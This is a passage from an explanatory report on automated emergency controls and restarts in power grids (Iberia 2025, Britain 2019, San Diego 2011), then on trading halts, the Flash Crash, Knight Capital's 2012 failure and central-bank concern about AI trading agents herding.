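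The rule for conventional stations was also a poor guide to what they would do in an emergency. A station complied if its reactive power was adequate in 75 per cent of the five-minute samples in each hour. It could therefore miss three of the twelve samples, and the whole collapse, which took less than 90 seconds, could fall between two of them. The panel found that some stations did not meet even this standard. Red Eléctrica's operators were the backup for this service, but they could not easily have noticed it failing because, according to pv magazine, they had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

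### The case against more automation

An automatic reactor measures voltage and changes it, so it can interact badly with other controllers that do the same. Suppose ten reactors in one area each lower the voltage by 3 kV, connecting when it exceeds 420 kV and disconnecting when it falls below 400 kV. If the voltage reaches 422 kV and all ten connect together, it drops to 392 kV. All ten then disconnect, the voltage returns to 422 kV, and the cycle starts again. EPRI says designers must size and distribute the devices carefully to avoid this kind of problem.

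One remedy is to coordinate the relays. If each reactor waits two seconds longer than the one before it, the first lowers the voltage to 419 kV and the others never act.

Oscillations are another hazard, because a controller could respond to a swing as if it were a lasting rise. At 0.2 Hz a full swing takes five seconds, so voltage stays above its average for only about 2.5 seconds at a time. A controller that waited five seconds before acting would not respond to such swings. In the example, all ten reactors could still connect within 23 seconds if voltage stayed high. Without them, a voltage rising at 0.5 kV per second would take 30 seconds to get from 420 to 435 kV. A controller could therefore probably wait long enough to ignore the swings and still act in time to help, but a real scheme would need simulation with the plants' actual settings.

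A different objection concerns the operators. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set it out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial process control. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which often means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this leaves people badly prepared for the hardest part of the job:

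- Operators lose skills they rarely use, and they learn how a process behaves largely by controlling it.
- People are poor at watching for rare events, and lose concentration within about half an hour.
- An automatic controller can hide a growing problem by compensating for it until it runs out of capacity.
- If a computer makes decisions because it is faster or better than a person, that person can't reliably check them as they happen.

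Later research supports much of this. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened people's performance when the automation failed, especially if it chose actions as well as presenting information. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors at four Polish centres detected growths in 28.4 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies before AI assistance was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

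None of these studies involved grid operators, but Bainbridge's point that automation can hide problems applies to reactors. Automatic reactors could keep voltage normal all morning while the number still available to connect fell towards zero. An operator who watched only the voltage would see nothing wrong until the reserve ran out. The control room needs a display of the remaining reserve and an alarm that sounds well before it runs out.

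The loss of skill is a weaker reason to keep reactor switching manual. Red Eléctrica's operators had plenty of practice that morning, but they still could not connect enough reactors in a minute. Their experience was also becoming less useful, because grids with many inverters can fail with much less warning. EPRI points out that experienced operators learned on grids dominated by large spinning generators, which usually gave several early signs of trouble. Operators need to understand how grids with many inverters fail, whether or not they switch the reactors themselves.

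### A test for each action

The objections show that a fast response is not enough to justify automating an action. It also matters how often the triggering signal is right, how much harm a mistaken action does, and how easily someone can undo it. A simple comparison combines these. Let

- p be the share of signals that indicate a real problem,
- B be the loss that a timely action prevents,
- C be the cost of acting when there is no problem,
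- q be the chance that a person would finish the action in time.

An automatic controller acts on every signal, so its average benefit per signal is pB − (1 − p)C. A person who always diagnosed the problem correctly would never act on a false signal, but would be in time only some of the time, which gives a benefit of qpB. Automation is better when

(1 − q) × p × B > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the loss that people would be too late to prevent, and the right side is the harm from false actions that they would have avoided. Comparing the response window with the time people need gives an estimate of q. C is lower for reversible actions, because a false action that someone can undo in a minute does harm for only a minute. The comparison assumes that people have perfect judgement, which favours leaving the action to them, so an action that still passes has a strong case for automation.

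For the reactors, q was close to zero once the voltage began its final rise. A false action lowers the local voltage for a few minutes and wears the switch a little, and an operator can reverse it. The signal is a direct measurement at the substation, and a delay of a few seconds filters out most brief swings. A blackout surely does far more than a thousand times the harm of one unnecessary switching, but even at that ratio, automation would be better if just one signal in a thousand were real.

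This result holds for one reactor at a time. If a faulty measurement or a bad shared setting connected every reactor in a region at once, the voltage could collapse and C would be very large. A sensible scheme would use separate measurements, stagger the delays and limit how many reactors can connect before an operator confirms that more are needed. The limit must still let enough reactors connect automatically to control a voltage rise as fast as the one in April 2025, or the response will again depend on an operator.

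The same test gives different answers for other actions on the Iberian grid:

| Action | Response window | Cost of a false action, and whether people can undo it | Quality of the signal | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect a reactor when voltage is high | About a minute | Low; reversible within minutes | Good, after a short delay | Controller |
| Adjust a plant's reactive power | Seconds | Low; continuously adjustable | Good | Controller |
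| Disconnect a plant when voltage is high | A fraction of a second to seconds | High during a cascade; slow to reverse | Mixed, since the relay sees only local voltage | Controller, with a coordinated threshold and delay |
| Cut exports to damp an oscillation | Minutes | Moderate; reversible, but can raise voltage | Mixed, since oscillations have several causes | People, with software that predicts the effect on voltage |
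| Schedule another plant to control voltage | Hours | Mainly money | Uncertain, since it depends on forecasts | People |

Cutting exports is the hardest case to decide. The operators had several minutes and did damp the oscillations, so q was high. But they also had to judge whether an oscillation was natural, which calls for changing how power flows, or forced, which calls for finding and removing its source. EPRI points out that a forced oscillation can resemble a natural one closely enough to mislead operators. A controller that applied the usual remedy automatically would have raised the voltage as the operators did, only sooner.

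Scheduling another plant is clearly a job for people, but the test does not ensure that they do it. Endesa gave EPRI recordings of calls in which Red Eléctrica's operators discussed a shortage of voltage control in the south. The operators cited the market's order of dispatch, which runs the cheapest plants first, as an obstacle to getting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether they believed they could override that order. When a decision is left to people, they therefore also need to be told beforehand that they may make it, even when it costs money.

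Some actions should neither be automated nor left to people. For example, one way to stop an overvoltage is to deliberately black out the affected area to save the rest of the grid. People would be too slow to do this, and a controller that did it by mistake would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. EPRI calls this option very risky and prefers to add equipment that adjusts reactive power continuously, so that a deliberate blackout isn't needed. The Energy Institute reported that Red Eléctrica has also asked for such equipment.

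Since 17 March 2026, renewable plants in Spain that pass Red Eléctrica's tests have been able to follow its voltage instructions in real time instead of holding a fixed power factor. Of the 32.5 gigawatts eligible, 15 had qualified by late October, according to *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026), although not all qualified plants provide the service continuously.

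## Automatic emergency schemes and the restart afterwards

Cutting power to whole districts and splitting a grid in two are among the most drastic actions on a power network, and among those that leave people the least time to decide. Engineers therefore build them into automatic emergency schemes, which act in seconds. Restoring power afterwards can take operators most of a day.

### How fast frequency falls

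Suppose a 50 Hz grid is carrying 30,000 MW when it loses 3,000 MW of generation. Its spinning machines hold enough energy to supply the whole load for four seconds. Until other controls respond, that energy makes up the missing 3,000 MW, and the machines slow down. The frequency at first falls at

rate = P × f / (2 × H × S)

where P is the missing power, f the normal frequency, H the stored energy in seconds of full load, and S the size of the system. The 2 is there because rotational energy depends on the square of speed, so a machine that slows by one per cent gives up about two per cent of its energy. In this case

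3,000 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30,000) = 0.625 Hz per second

At that rate, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. No person can notice the loss, choose which customers to cut off and send the command in that time.

On a real grid, governors and batteries start to respond within the first second or two, and many motors draw less power as they slow, so frequency usually falls more slowly than in the example. But grids with more inverters and fewer spinning generators tend to have less stored energy. If the example grid had two seconds of stored energy instead of four, its frequency would fall to 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds.

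### Load shedding in stages

Under-frequency load shedding disconnects customers in blocks as the frequency passes a series of thresholds. Relays at local substations measure the frequency themselves, so the scheme needs no central command. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) set these values, as percentages of national load:

| Area | First stage | Last mandatory stage | Total cut by then | Fewest steps | Largest step |
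|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 5% at 49 Hz | 48 Hz | 45% | 6 | 10% |
| Nordic countries | 5% at 48.7–48.8 Hz | 48 Hz | 30% | 2 | 15% |
| Great Britain | 5% at 48.8 Hz | 48 Hz | 50% | 4 | 10% |
| Ireland | 6% at 48.85 Hz | 48.5 Hz | 60% | 6 | 12% |

At the time of the 2003 blackout, North American schemes had to cut at least 25 to 30 per cent of load, generally starting at 59.3 Hz. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the last step came just above 57.5 Hz, the frequency at which generators' own relays begin to disconnect them. The order matters because losing a generator before the last customers are cut off offsets some of the load reduction.

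The example grid shows why the cuts come in steps. Suppose it follows the continental rule, which cuts five per cent of demand at 49 Hz and another eight per cent at each 0.2 Hz below that. The first stage cuts 1,500 MW, which halves the shortage and slows the fall to about 0.31 Hz per second. After another 0.64 seconds the frequency reaches 48.8 Hz, and the second stage cuts 2,400 MW more. The grid has now lost 3,000 MW of supply and 3,900 MW of demand, so the frequency rises again. The scheme has cut 900 MW too much, but a single 45 per cent stage would have cut 13,500 MW and left a surplus large enough to trip generators on high frequency.

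The example ignores the time that relays and breakers take to act. If they take 0.2 seconds, a frequency falling faster than 1 Hz per second passes the second threshold before the first cut takes effect. The stages then merge, and the scheme can no longer stop after cutting roughly the right amount of load.

This happened briefly in Spain on 28 April 2025, during the overvoltage collapse that load shedding could not stop. Two earlier stages had disconnected 2,037 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants, according to the Spanish government committee's report on the blackout, *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*. The frequency then fell from 49 to 48 Hz in 1.44 seconds, passing through all six stages that disconnect customers. It crossed the first two thresholds 0.16 seconds apart. The time between crossings grew to 0.44 seconds as the cuts took effect, then shrank again while more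 generators disconnected.

Rooftop solar weakens these schemes in a different way. If a feeder's customers use 10 MW and their panels produce 6 MW, disconnecting it reduces the load on the grid by only 4 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. A planner therefore can't work out the relief from the list of feeders alone, because disconnecting the same feeder may reduce the shortage at night but worsen it at noon. According to Power Magazine, the experts who investigated the Iberian blackout suggested a control that stops the relay from disconnecting a feeder that is sending power back to the grid.

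### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Load shedding prevented a much larger blackout in Great Britain on 9 August 2019. At 16:52, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Relays cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, but the Hornsea One offshore wind farm lost 737 MW almost at once, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station lost another 244 MW. Several hundred megawatts of small generators also disconnected, many because their own relays reacted to how quickly the frequency was changing.

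The system operator, National Grid ESO, was holding about 1,000 MW of automatic reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it had to plan for. That reserve stopped the fall in frequency at about 49.1 Hz. The frequency had begun to recover when a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped, which brought the total loss to roughly 1,700 MW. Seventy-six seconds after the lightning strike, the frequency reached 48.8 Hz and the first stage of load shedding cut off just under 1,000 MW of demand.

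About 1.1 million customers lost power, and all had it back within 45 minutes. The railways took much longer to recover. Protection systems on around 60 trains of one type shut them down because of the low frequency, and drivers could restart only about half of them. The rest had to wait for a technician, which left passengers stranded and blocked the lines for hours.

The grid's scheme worked as intended, disconnecting about a twentieth of demand and keeping the rest supplied. Its task was easier than in Spain because the frequency took over a minute to reach the first threshold, voltage was under control, and only one stage had to act.

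### The US Southwest, 8 September 2011

In the blackout that hit San Diego on 8 September 2011, two emergency schemes and the load-shedding relays worked against each other. San Diego normally received power from Arizona along a 500 kV line to the east and from the Los Angeles area along five 230 kV lines to the north. After the eastern line tripped at about 15:27, more power flowed through the northern lines. A scheme at the San Onofre nuclear station was set to disconnect all five northern lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amperes.

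A second scheme protected equipment on the neighbouring Imperial Irrigation District's grid. It watched the S Line, which connected that grid to San Diego's. If too much power flowed towards Imperial, the scheme disconnected generators in Mexico and then, if necessary, the line itself. FERC and NERC reconstructed how the current on the northern lines changed:

| Time | Event | Current on the five lines |
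|---|---|---|
| 15:35:40 | Two transformers near Yuma trip | 7,400 A |
| By 15:37:42 | More transformers and a small power plant trip | 7,800 A |
| 15:37:55 | A zone 3 relay trips a line into Imperial's grid | 8,400 A |
| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme disconnects 432 MW of generation | 9,500 A |
| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme disconnects the S Line | 8,700 A |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme disconnects all five lines | 0 |

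San Diego was relying on the generators that the S Line scheme disconnected, so it drew the missing power from the north, which further overloaded the other five lines. In the investigators' simulation, disconnecting only the S Line reduced the current to about 7,730 A. Imperial would still have lost power, but San Diego would probably have kept it.

The S Line scheme also acted when the transformer it protected was far from overloaded, at 38 per cent of its normal rating. The transformer's own overload relay would not have tripped below 178 per cent. Imperial had since added another transformer, so the investigators doubted that the scheme was still needed.

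Once the five lines opened, load shedding had to balance the isolated area, which included San Diego, Yuma and part of Mexico's Baja California. The relays cut 3,080 MW of load around San Diego, 512 MW in Mexico and 209 MW around Yuma, about 3,800 MW in total. The area had been importing roughly 3,400 MW, so this should have been enough. But generators in Mexico with a combined output of 589 MW tripped during the shedding, turning a surplus of about 400 MW into a shortage of about 190 MW.

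The frequency paused at about 57.2 Hz. Relays set to operate at 57.3 Hz also disconnected three generating units near San Diego, which had been producing 520 MW. Most of the other generators would have stayed on until 57 Hz. The area broke into three pieces, and by 15:38:38, 17 seconds after the separation, all three had blacked out, leaving 2.7 million customers without power.

Operators might have prevented the separation by cutting load earlier, but none of them were watching the 8,000 A limit. The Californian system operator had an alarm for a lower limit on the same lines, 2,500 MW, and believed it had 30 minutes to get back under it. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have cut 240 MW in about two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to. FERC and NERC equate 8,000 A with 3,100 MW, so that cut would have lowered the final current by about 620 A, from 8,700 A to about 8,080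 A, which is still slightly above the limit. Operators would have needed a larger cut, or a setting that left the Mexican generators connected.

An emergency scheme is itself a controller that can fail. Southern California Edison had classified its San Onofre scheme as a "Safety Net" and believed that this exempted it from study. The scheme had never operated before. When the investigators simulated an accidental operation on an otherwise healthy grid, they found that it could black out San Diego whenever the area's load was above about 3,500 MW. The load had been that high for 851 hours in 2010, about a tenth of the year. The investigators recommended checking this risk promptly and, if necessary, switching the scheme off in the meantime.

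### Whether to split a grid on purpose

Load shedding cuts power to some customers throughout an area. Another option is to disconnect the troubled region from its neighbours before the failure spreads. After the 2003 blackout, the Task Force's investigators simulated schemes that would detect an approaching cascade and separate the grid at chosen boundaries. They concluded that such schemes "would have been ineffective" on the day of the blackout.

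Separation can itself destabilise a grid. A region that imports power suddenly has too little, while its neighbours have too much. When the north-east split off in 2003, the rest of the eastern grid had a surplus of about 3,700 MW and a frequency of 60.3 Hz. The eastern half of New York shed 7,115 MW of load and still collapsed.

The other problem is that no signal would have triggered the scheme in time. The surge of power into Michigan reversed within two seconds, and about six seconds after the surge began, ordinary line relays had cut off the whole north-east. A scheme triggered by the surge would have acted little sooner than those relays. To act well before the surge, it would have had to treat a stressed but stable grid as beyond saving, which would have caused many unnecessary blackouts in other years.

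Supporters of planned separation can answer that it works when engineers choose the boundary and the signal well. The lines between Spain and France have relays that detect when generators on the two sides are no longer turning in step. On 28 April 2025 the two sides lost step at 12:33:19.6. The relays let two swings of power pass, and one relay opened the first line 1.8 seconds after the loss of step. The separation couldn't save Spain, but according to ENTSO-E the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, apart from a small area of France near the border. Loss of step is a much clearer signal than an overload, because the two sides can't simply settle back together afterwards.

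An isolated region can survive too if it has enough generation of its own. New England did so in 2003, though by luck, since nobody had planned the separation. The Balearic Islands did so in 2025. They connect to the Spanish mainland only by a direct-current cable, which carries power without tying the two frequencies together. When the mainland grid collapsed, the islands lost 96.5 MW of imports. Their frequency fell to 49.009 Hz, just above the level at which continental load shedding starts, and local generators restored it without any customer losing power. Direct-current links protected Québec in a similar way in 2003.

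The evidence favours planned separation at a few well-chosen boundaries to protect the healthy side of a grid after the other side has lost synchronism with it. The evidence is weaker for splitting a large, meshed grid early in the hope of saving both halves. San Diego's scheme had a fixed boundary and a clear signal, but it failed because nobody had checked whether the isolated side could balance its own supply and demand.

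### Why restarting takes small steps

Restarting a collapsed grid is hard because most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Some, usually hydroelectric plants, can start without outside power, which engineers call a black start. Operators use these plants, or a line from a neighbouring country, to restore power to a short stretch of the grid. They add generators and customers a little at a time, and later join the separately powered areas.

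The same formula that describes a collapse explains the small steps. Suppose an island has 500 MW of running generation and four seconds of stored energy. Connecting a 50 MW block of customers lowers the frequency at

50 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 500) = 0.625 Hz per second

Reconnecting a medium-sized town to a small, newly restarted section of the grid can be as dangerous to that section as the failure of several large power stations is to a whole country. If the town's demand is a tenth of the section's total, frequency falls as fast as it would if a 30,000 MW grid lost 3,000 MW, which is also a tenth.

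Reconnected customers also draw more power than they did before the outage, because after hours without power their refrigerators, pumps and air conditioners all start together. If the 50 MW block briefly drew 100 MW, the frequency would fall at 1.25 Hz per second and reach 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds. The island's own load shedding might then disconnect customers the operators had just reconnected.

Equipment that can control how quickly it returns therefore needs a ramp limit. If data centres with 1,000 MW of load used battery systems like Schneider Electric's, the full load would return in ten seconds at the typical rate, before governors had responded fully. At the slowest setting, it would return over five minutes, and generators could follow it. Ordinary customers can't control how quickly their load returns, so operators limit the size of each block of load and wait for the frequency to settle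 before adding the next.

Before two islands are joined, their voltages have to match, and their generators have to be turning at nearly the same speed and in the same position. FERC and NERC warn that closing a breaker when the differences are too large can damage generators or make the grid unstable again.

A distributor that reconnects its customers too early can undo this work. In Britain in 2019, one company began reconnecting customers before the system operator gave permission. The regulator, Ofgem, found that this had not affected the recovery but could have in other circumstances, and the company agreed to pay £1.5 million.

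### The failed restarts in Spain

Spain had restoration plans for seven zones, based on hydroelectric plants that could start on their own. It also had live connections to France and Morocco within about half an hour of the collapse. The Spanish government's committee lists these steps:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | France supplies voltage to a substation in the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Morocco supplies voltage to the south, with 100 MW of support |
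| 13:07 | The first customers get power back near Irún, a load of 31 MW |
| 14:34 | The supply from Morocco trips, and the southern island has to start again |
| 15:14 | The first thermal generating unit connects |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Operators join the main islands together |
| About 22:30 | About half of demand is back |
| 07:00 the next day | 99.95% of demand is back |

Eight black-start islands were running in Spain by 15:30, after failed first attempts and repeated line trips, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest. Power Magazine lists failures in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Operators had to restore power to those areas from neighbouring zones. The government's committee found that several plants legally required to start on their own could not do so stably. They joined only once they received voltage from elsewhere, which delayed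 the rest of the plan.

Some islands were unstable because operators couldn't control the renewable generation inside them. Reconnecting a line in an area with many rooftop panels may restore solar generation along with demand, and too much generation can destabilize a small island as badly as too little. Because communications had failed, distribution companies could not operate some substations remotely, even after voltage had returned, and had to send crews by road. Voice systems at some distributors and generators were also down, so control rooms had trouble reaching those crews.

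The restoration was still fast for a collapse of this size. Red Eléctrica had restored power to every transmission substation by 04:00, less than 16 hours after the blackout (Red Eléctrica, 2025), and the government's committee says experts in Spain and abroad have praised its speed. But Spain could draw on two neighbours that still had power. If they had lost power too, the zones that failed to start on their own would have waited much longer.

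San Diego had the same advantage in 2011. Every affected company could get power from its own or a neighbour's grid, so none needed a black start, yet San Diego's utility took 12 hours to restore all its load. Around Yuma, two transformers tripped and delayed the restoration because their relays were set to operate below the transformers' emergency rating. These settings affected the restart as much as the original emergency, and a study that ended at the blackout would have missed them.

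Emergency stops get much more attention than restarts, including in the rules. The European Commission requires network operators to test their load-shedding relays at intervals that each country sets. The experts who studied the Iberian blackout wanted similar discipline for the restart, with realistic black-start and island tests at least every three years, joint exercises for the companies involved, and 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks. The trade site Digital Substation says plants should also repeat the tests after significant changes to their voltage regulators or protection.

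Such tests are expensive and put some stress on the equipment. A cheaper test, in which a plant starts one generator with no customers connected, would probably have missed much of what went wrong in Spain, where plants had trouble staying stable after they started. The experts therefore want the tests to include real demand, such as pumps or batteries. An emergency stop needs a tested restart because, without one, the people who have to decide whether to use the stop can't know how long its effects will last.

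## What trading halts show about participants who expect the stop

An impending relay trip doesn't increase the load on a power line. Engineers can therefore set load shedding to start at a fixed frequency, such as 49 Hz, without the threshold causing the frequency to fall.

Traders, by contrast, can find out when an exchange will stop them and act before it does. Many exchanges suspend trading for a set time when prices move too far. They often call this a circuit breaker, but "trading halt" is clearer because nothing is physically disconnected. These halts provide some of the best evidence on how participants behave when they expect a stop.

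### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The US securities and futures regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced this "Flash Crash" in a joint report to one large sale made while traders were already nervous.

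The seller was a mutual fund company that wanted to protect shares it owned against a fall. At 14:32 it began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Its algorithm sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

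Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although few of the buyers wanted to keep the contracts. As with the reclosing controls and dip counters in Virginia, each program followed its own rule, and the harm came from how those rules interacted.

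By 14:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* also gives totals for "fundamental" traders, who trade to change their holdings rather than to resell within minutes. The sellers among them had sold a net 80,000 contracts since 14:32, and the buyers had bought about 50,000. That left about 30,000 for short-term traders, who did not want to hold them. The price fell by more than five per cent in four and a half minutes.

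At 14:45:28 the CME futures exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that the pause exists to prevent a run of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. When there are few buyers, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, much as the failure of one overloaded power line can overload others.

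After the pause, selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price rose, even though the algorithm kept running until 14:51. It sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in under six minutes, nearly three times as fast as before. So the price recovered because other people had become willing to buy, not because the algorithm had stopped selling.

It is much harder to show that the pause changed their minds. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, and may have been enough for new buy orders to arrive. But the price was also five per cent lower than it had been minutes earlier, which would probably have attracted buyers eventually. The pause did not protect individual shares, where buyers were withdrawing at about the same time. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause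 had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if important news broke.

The pause was also hard to anticipate, because whether it triggered depended on stop-loss orders waiting in the exchange's system, where other traders couldn't see them. The Flash Crash is therefore mildly encouraging evidence about unexpected stops, but we can learn little from it about stops that traders expect.

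Regulators next introduced halts that were easier to predict. From June 2010, exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved ten per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Anyone watching the price could tell how close it was to that limit.

### Why traders might rush towards a halt

Suppose an exchange will halt trading when the market is down seven per cent, and it is already down six. Someone who needs to sell today can wait for a better price, but the halt may come first and leave them unable to sell. Let

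- p be the chance that the halt comes before they sell,
- L be the loss they expect from being stuck,
- d be the discount they must accept to sell at once.

They do better to sell immediately if

p × L > d

If being stuck in a halt would cost shareholders three per cent of their shares' value and selling at once costs half a per cent, they should sell as soon as the probability of a halt exceeds one in six. Their sales lower the price, which makes a halt more likely and leads some of the other shareholders to sell too. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the halt threshold seems to attract the price.

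Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of how investors behave when they expect a trading halt. As MIT Sloan explains, they isolated the effect of the rule by comparing a market that had a halt with one that did not. Investors in the model can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so those who have borrowed to buy shares want to cut their borrowing before it starts. As the price nears the threshold, it swings more widely and trading surges, which makes the halt more likely. Chen and colleagues found support for these predictions in market data. In the model, a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall.

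### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days. The rules differed from the American ones in ways that the inequality suggests are important:

| | First halt | Second halt | Market closes for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 15 minutes at a 5% fall | None | 7% fall |
| United States, March 2020 | 15 minutes at a 7% fall | 15 minutes at a 13% fall | 20% fall |

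On 4 January, the first day of the new rules, Chinese shares fell five per cent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Soon after it resumed, the fall reached seven per cent and the market closed. On 7 January the same thing happened within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the rules that evening.

When trading in China resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day. They stood to lose a lot if that happened, and it was quickly becoming more likely, so rushing to sell made sense. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

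Different kinds of stop can also reinforce each other. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that also had individual limits on how far their price could rise in a day. By one measure, the pull of those limits on prices was six times as strong when the market index was within three percentage points of the threshold for a market-wide halt. The sample was small, so the exact multiple is unreliable.

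China's two market closures in four days, the second within minutes of trading resuming, are what we would expect from a strong magnet effect. But they don't show that the halts caused the falls, because investors had other reasons to sell, and prices kept falling later that month without the rules.

The American evidence is more favourable to halts. During the pandemic sell-off of March 2020, the US market fell far enough to trigger the first halt on four days, but never far enough to trigger the second. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that prices steadied and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. They also found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rush to sell. The federation has an interest in this result because it represents exchanges, which run the halts. The finding is still plausible, because an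 American trader caught by the first halt lost only 15 minutes and the next threshold was six percentage points away.

There have been too few market-wide halts to settle how participants behave when they expect one. Before March 2020, the last one in the United States was on 27 October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. On 16 March 2020 the market reached the threshold about a second after opening, so there was no period of trading near the threshold to study. Markets near a threshold are also usually reacting to bad news, and would be volatile whether or not a halt was coming.

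The evidence suggests that a stop is more likely to cause a rush if it lasts a long time and participants can see that it is close. Shortening the stop reduces L. Triggering it with something harder to predict than a price should also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* offers some theoretical support, with a model in which the magnet effect is smaller when the halt depends on volatility instead of a price level.

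Keeping the threshold secret would go further, but people can't deliberately avoid a limit they don't know about. Power grid operators in 1965 did not know the relay setting that started the blackout, and in 2011 no operators were watching the 8,000-ampere limit that cut off San Diego. Publishing the threshold and keeping the stop short is usually the better compromise.

### Limits that apply before an order leaves the firm

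A different approach is to check each order before it reaches the market. In November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. These brokers must have controls designed to block erroneous orders and any order that would put a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit. They must review the controls regularly, and their chief executive must certify them.

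When a limit depends on one firm's orders rather than on the market price, other traders have little to gain by rushing to trade before it is reached, and they don't know how close the firm is to it. The firm also gains nothing by hurrying, since sending orders faster only brings it to the limit sooner.

The argument for such limits rests on the failure on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure back nine years.

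Knight's order router split each customer order, called a parent, into smaller child orders for different exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and moved the counter elsewhere in the code in 2005, without testing whether the function still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the flag for switching on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the software to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

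When the market opened, the flag made that server run Power Peg. With the counter gone, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 1,500 a second. Knight was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold, and it lost more than $460 million.

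Knight's staff had time to prevent this. From 08:01, an hour and a half before the opening, Knight's systems sent them 97 e-mails mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from and had no written procedure for such an incident. At one point technicians removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

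The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sounded no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within the first second. The limit might have needed to be higher because the account also held positions from other sources, but at that pace even an automatic stop at $100 million would have acted in under a minute.

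A halt triggered by share prices would have been a much weaker safeguard. The SEC found that 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than ten per cent in price while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Many of the erroneous trades were therefore in stocks that probably never came near a ten per cent halt.

The market access rule was already in force when Knight suffered its loss, so the loss supports the case for the limits but does not show that the rule was effective. Knight checked orders before they reached its router but had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. Its chief executive's certification for 2012 was defective. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

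Limits on individual firms also can't prevent trouble caused by many firms acting at once, because a hundred firms could each stay within their limits and all sell in the same minute. Sales that cause trouble can also be deliberate, as in the Flash Crash, when the mutual fund company meant to sell every contract it sold.

### AI agents that trade

Central banks worry about that last problem with AI agents. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank was planning tests of whether agents would "herd" and amplify sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

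Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, set out its thinking in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents responded similarly to the same triggers, they "could amplify volatility in stress". She also thought that having a person approve every agent's action was "unlikely to be realistic".

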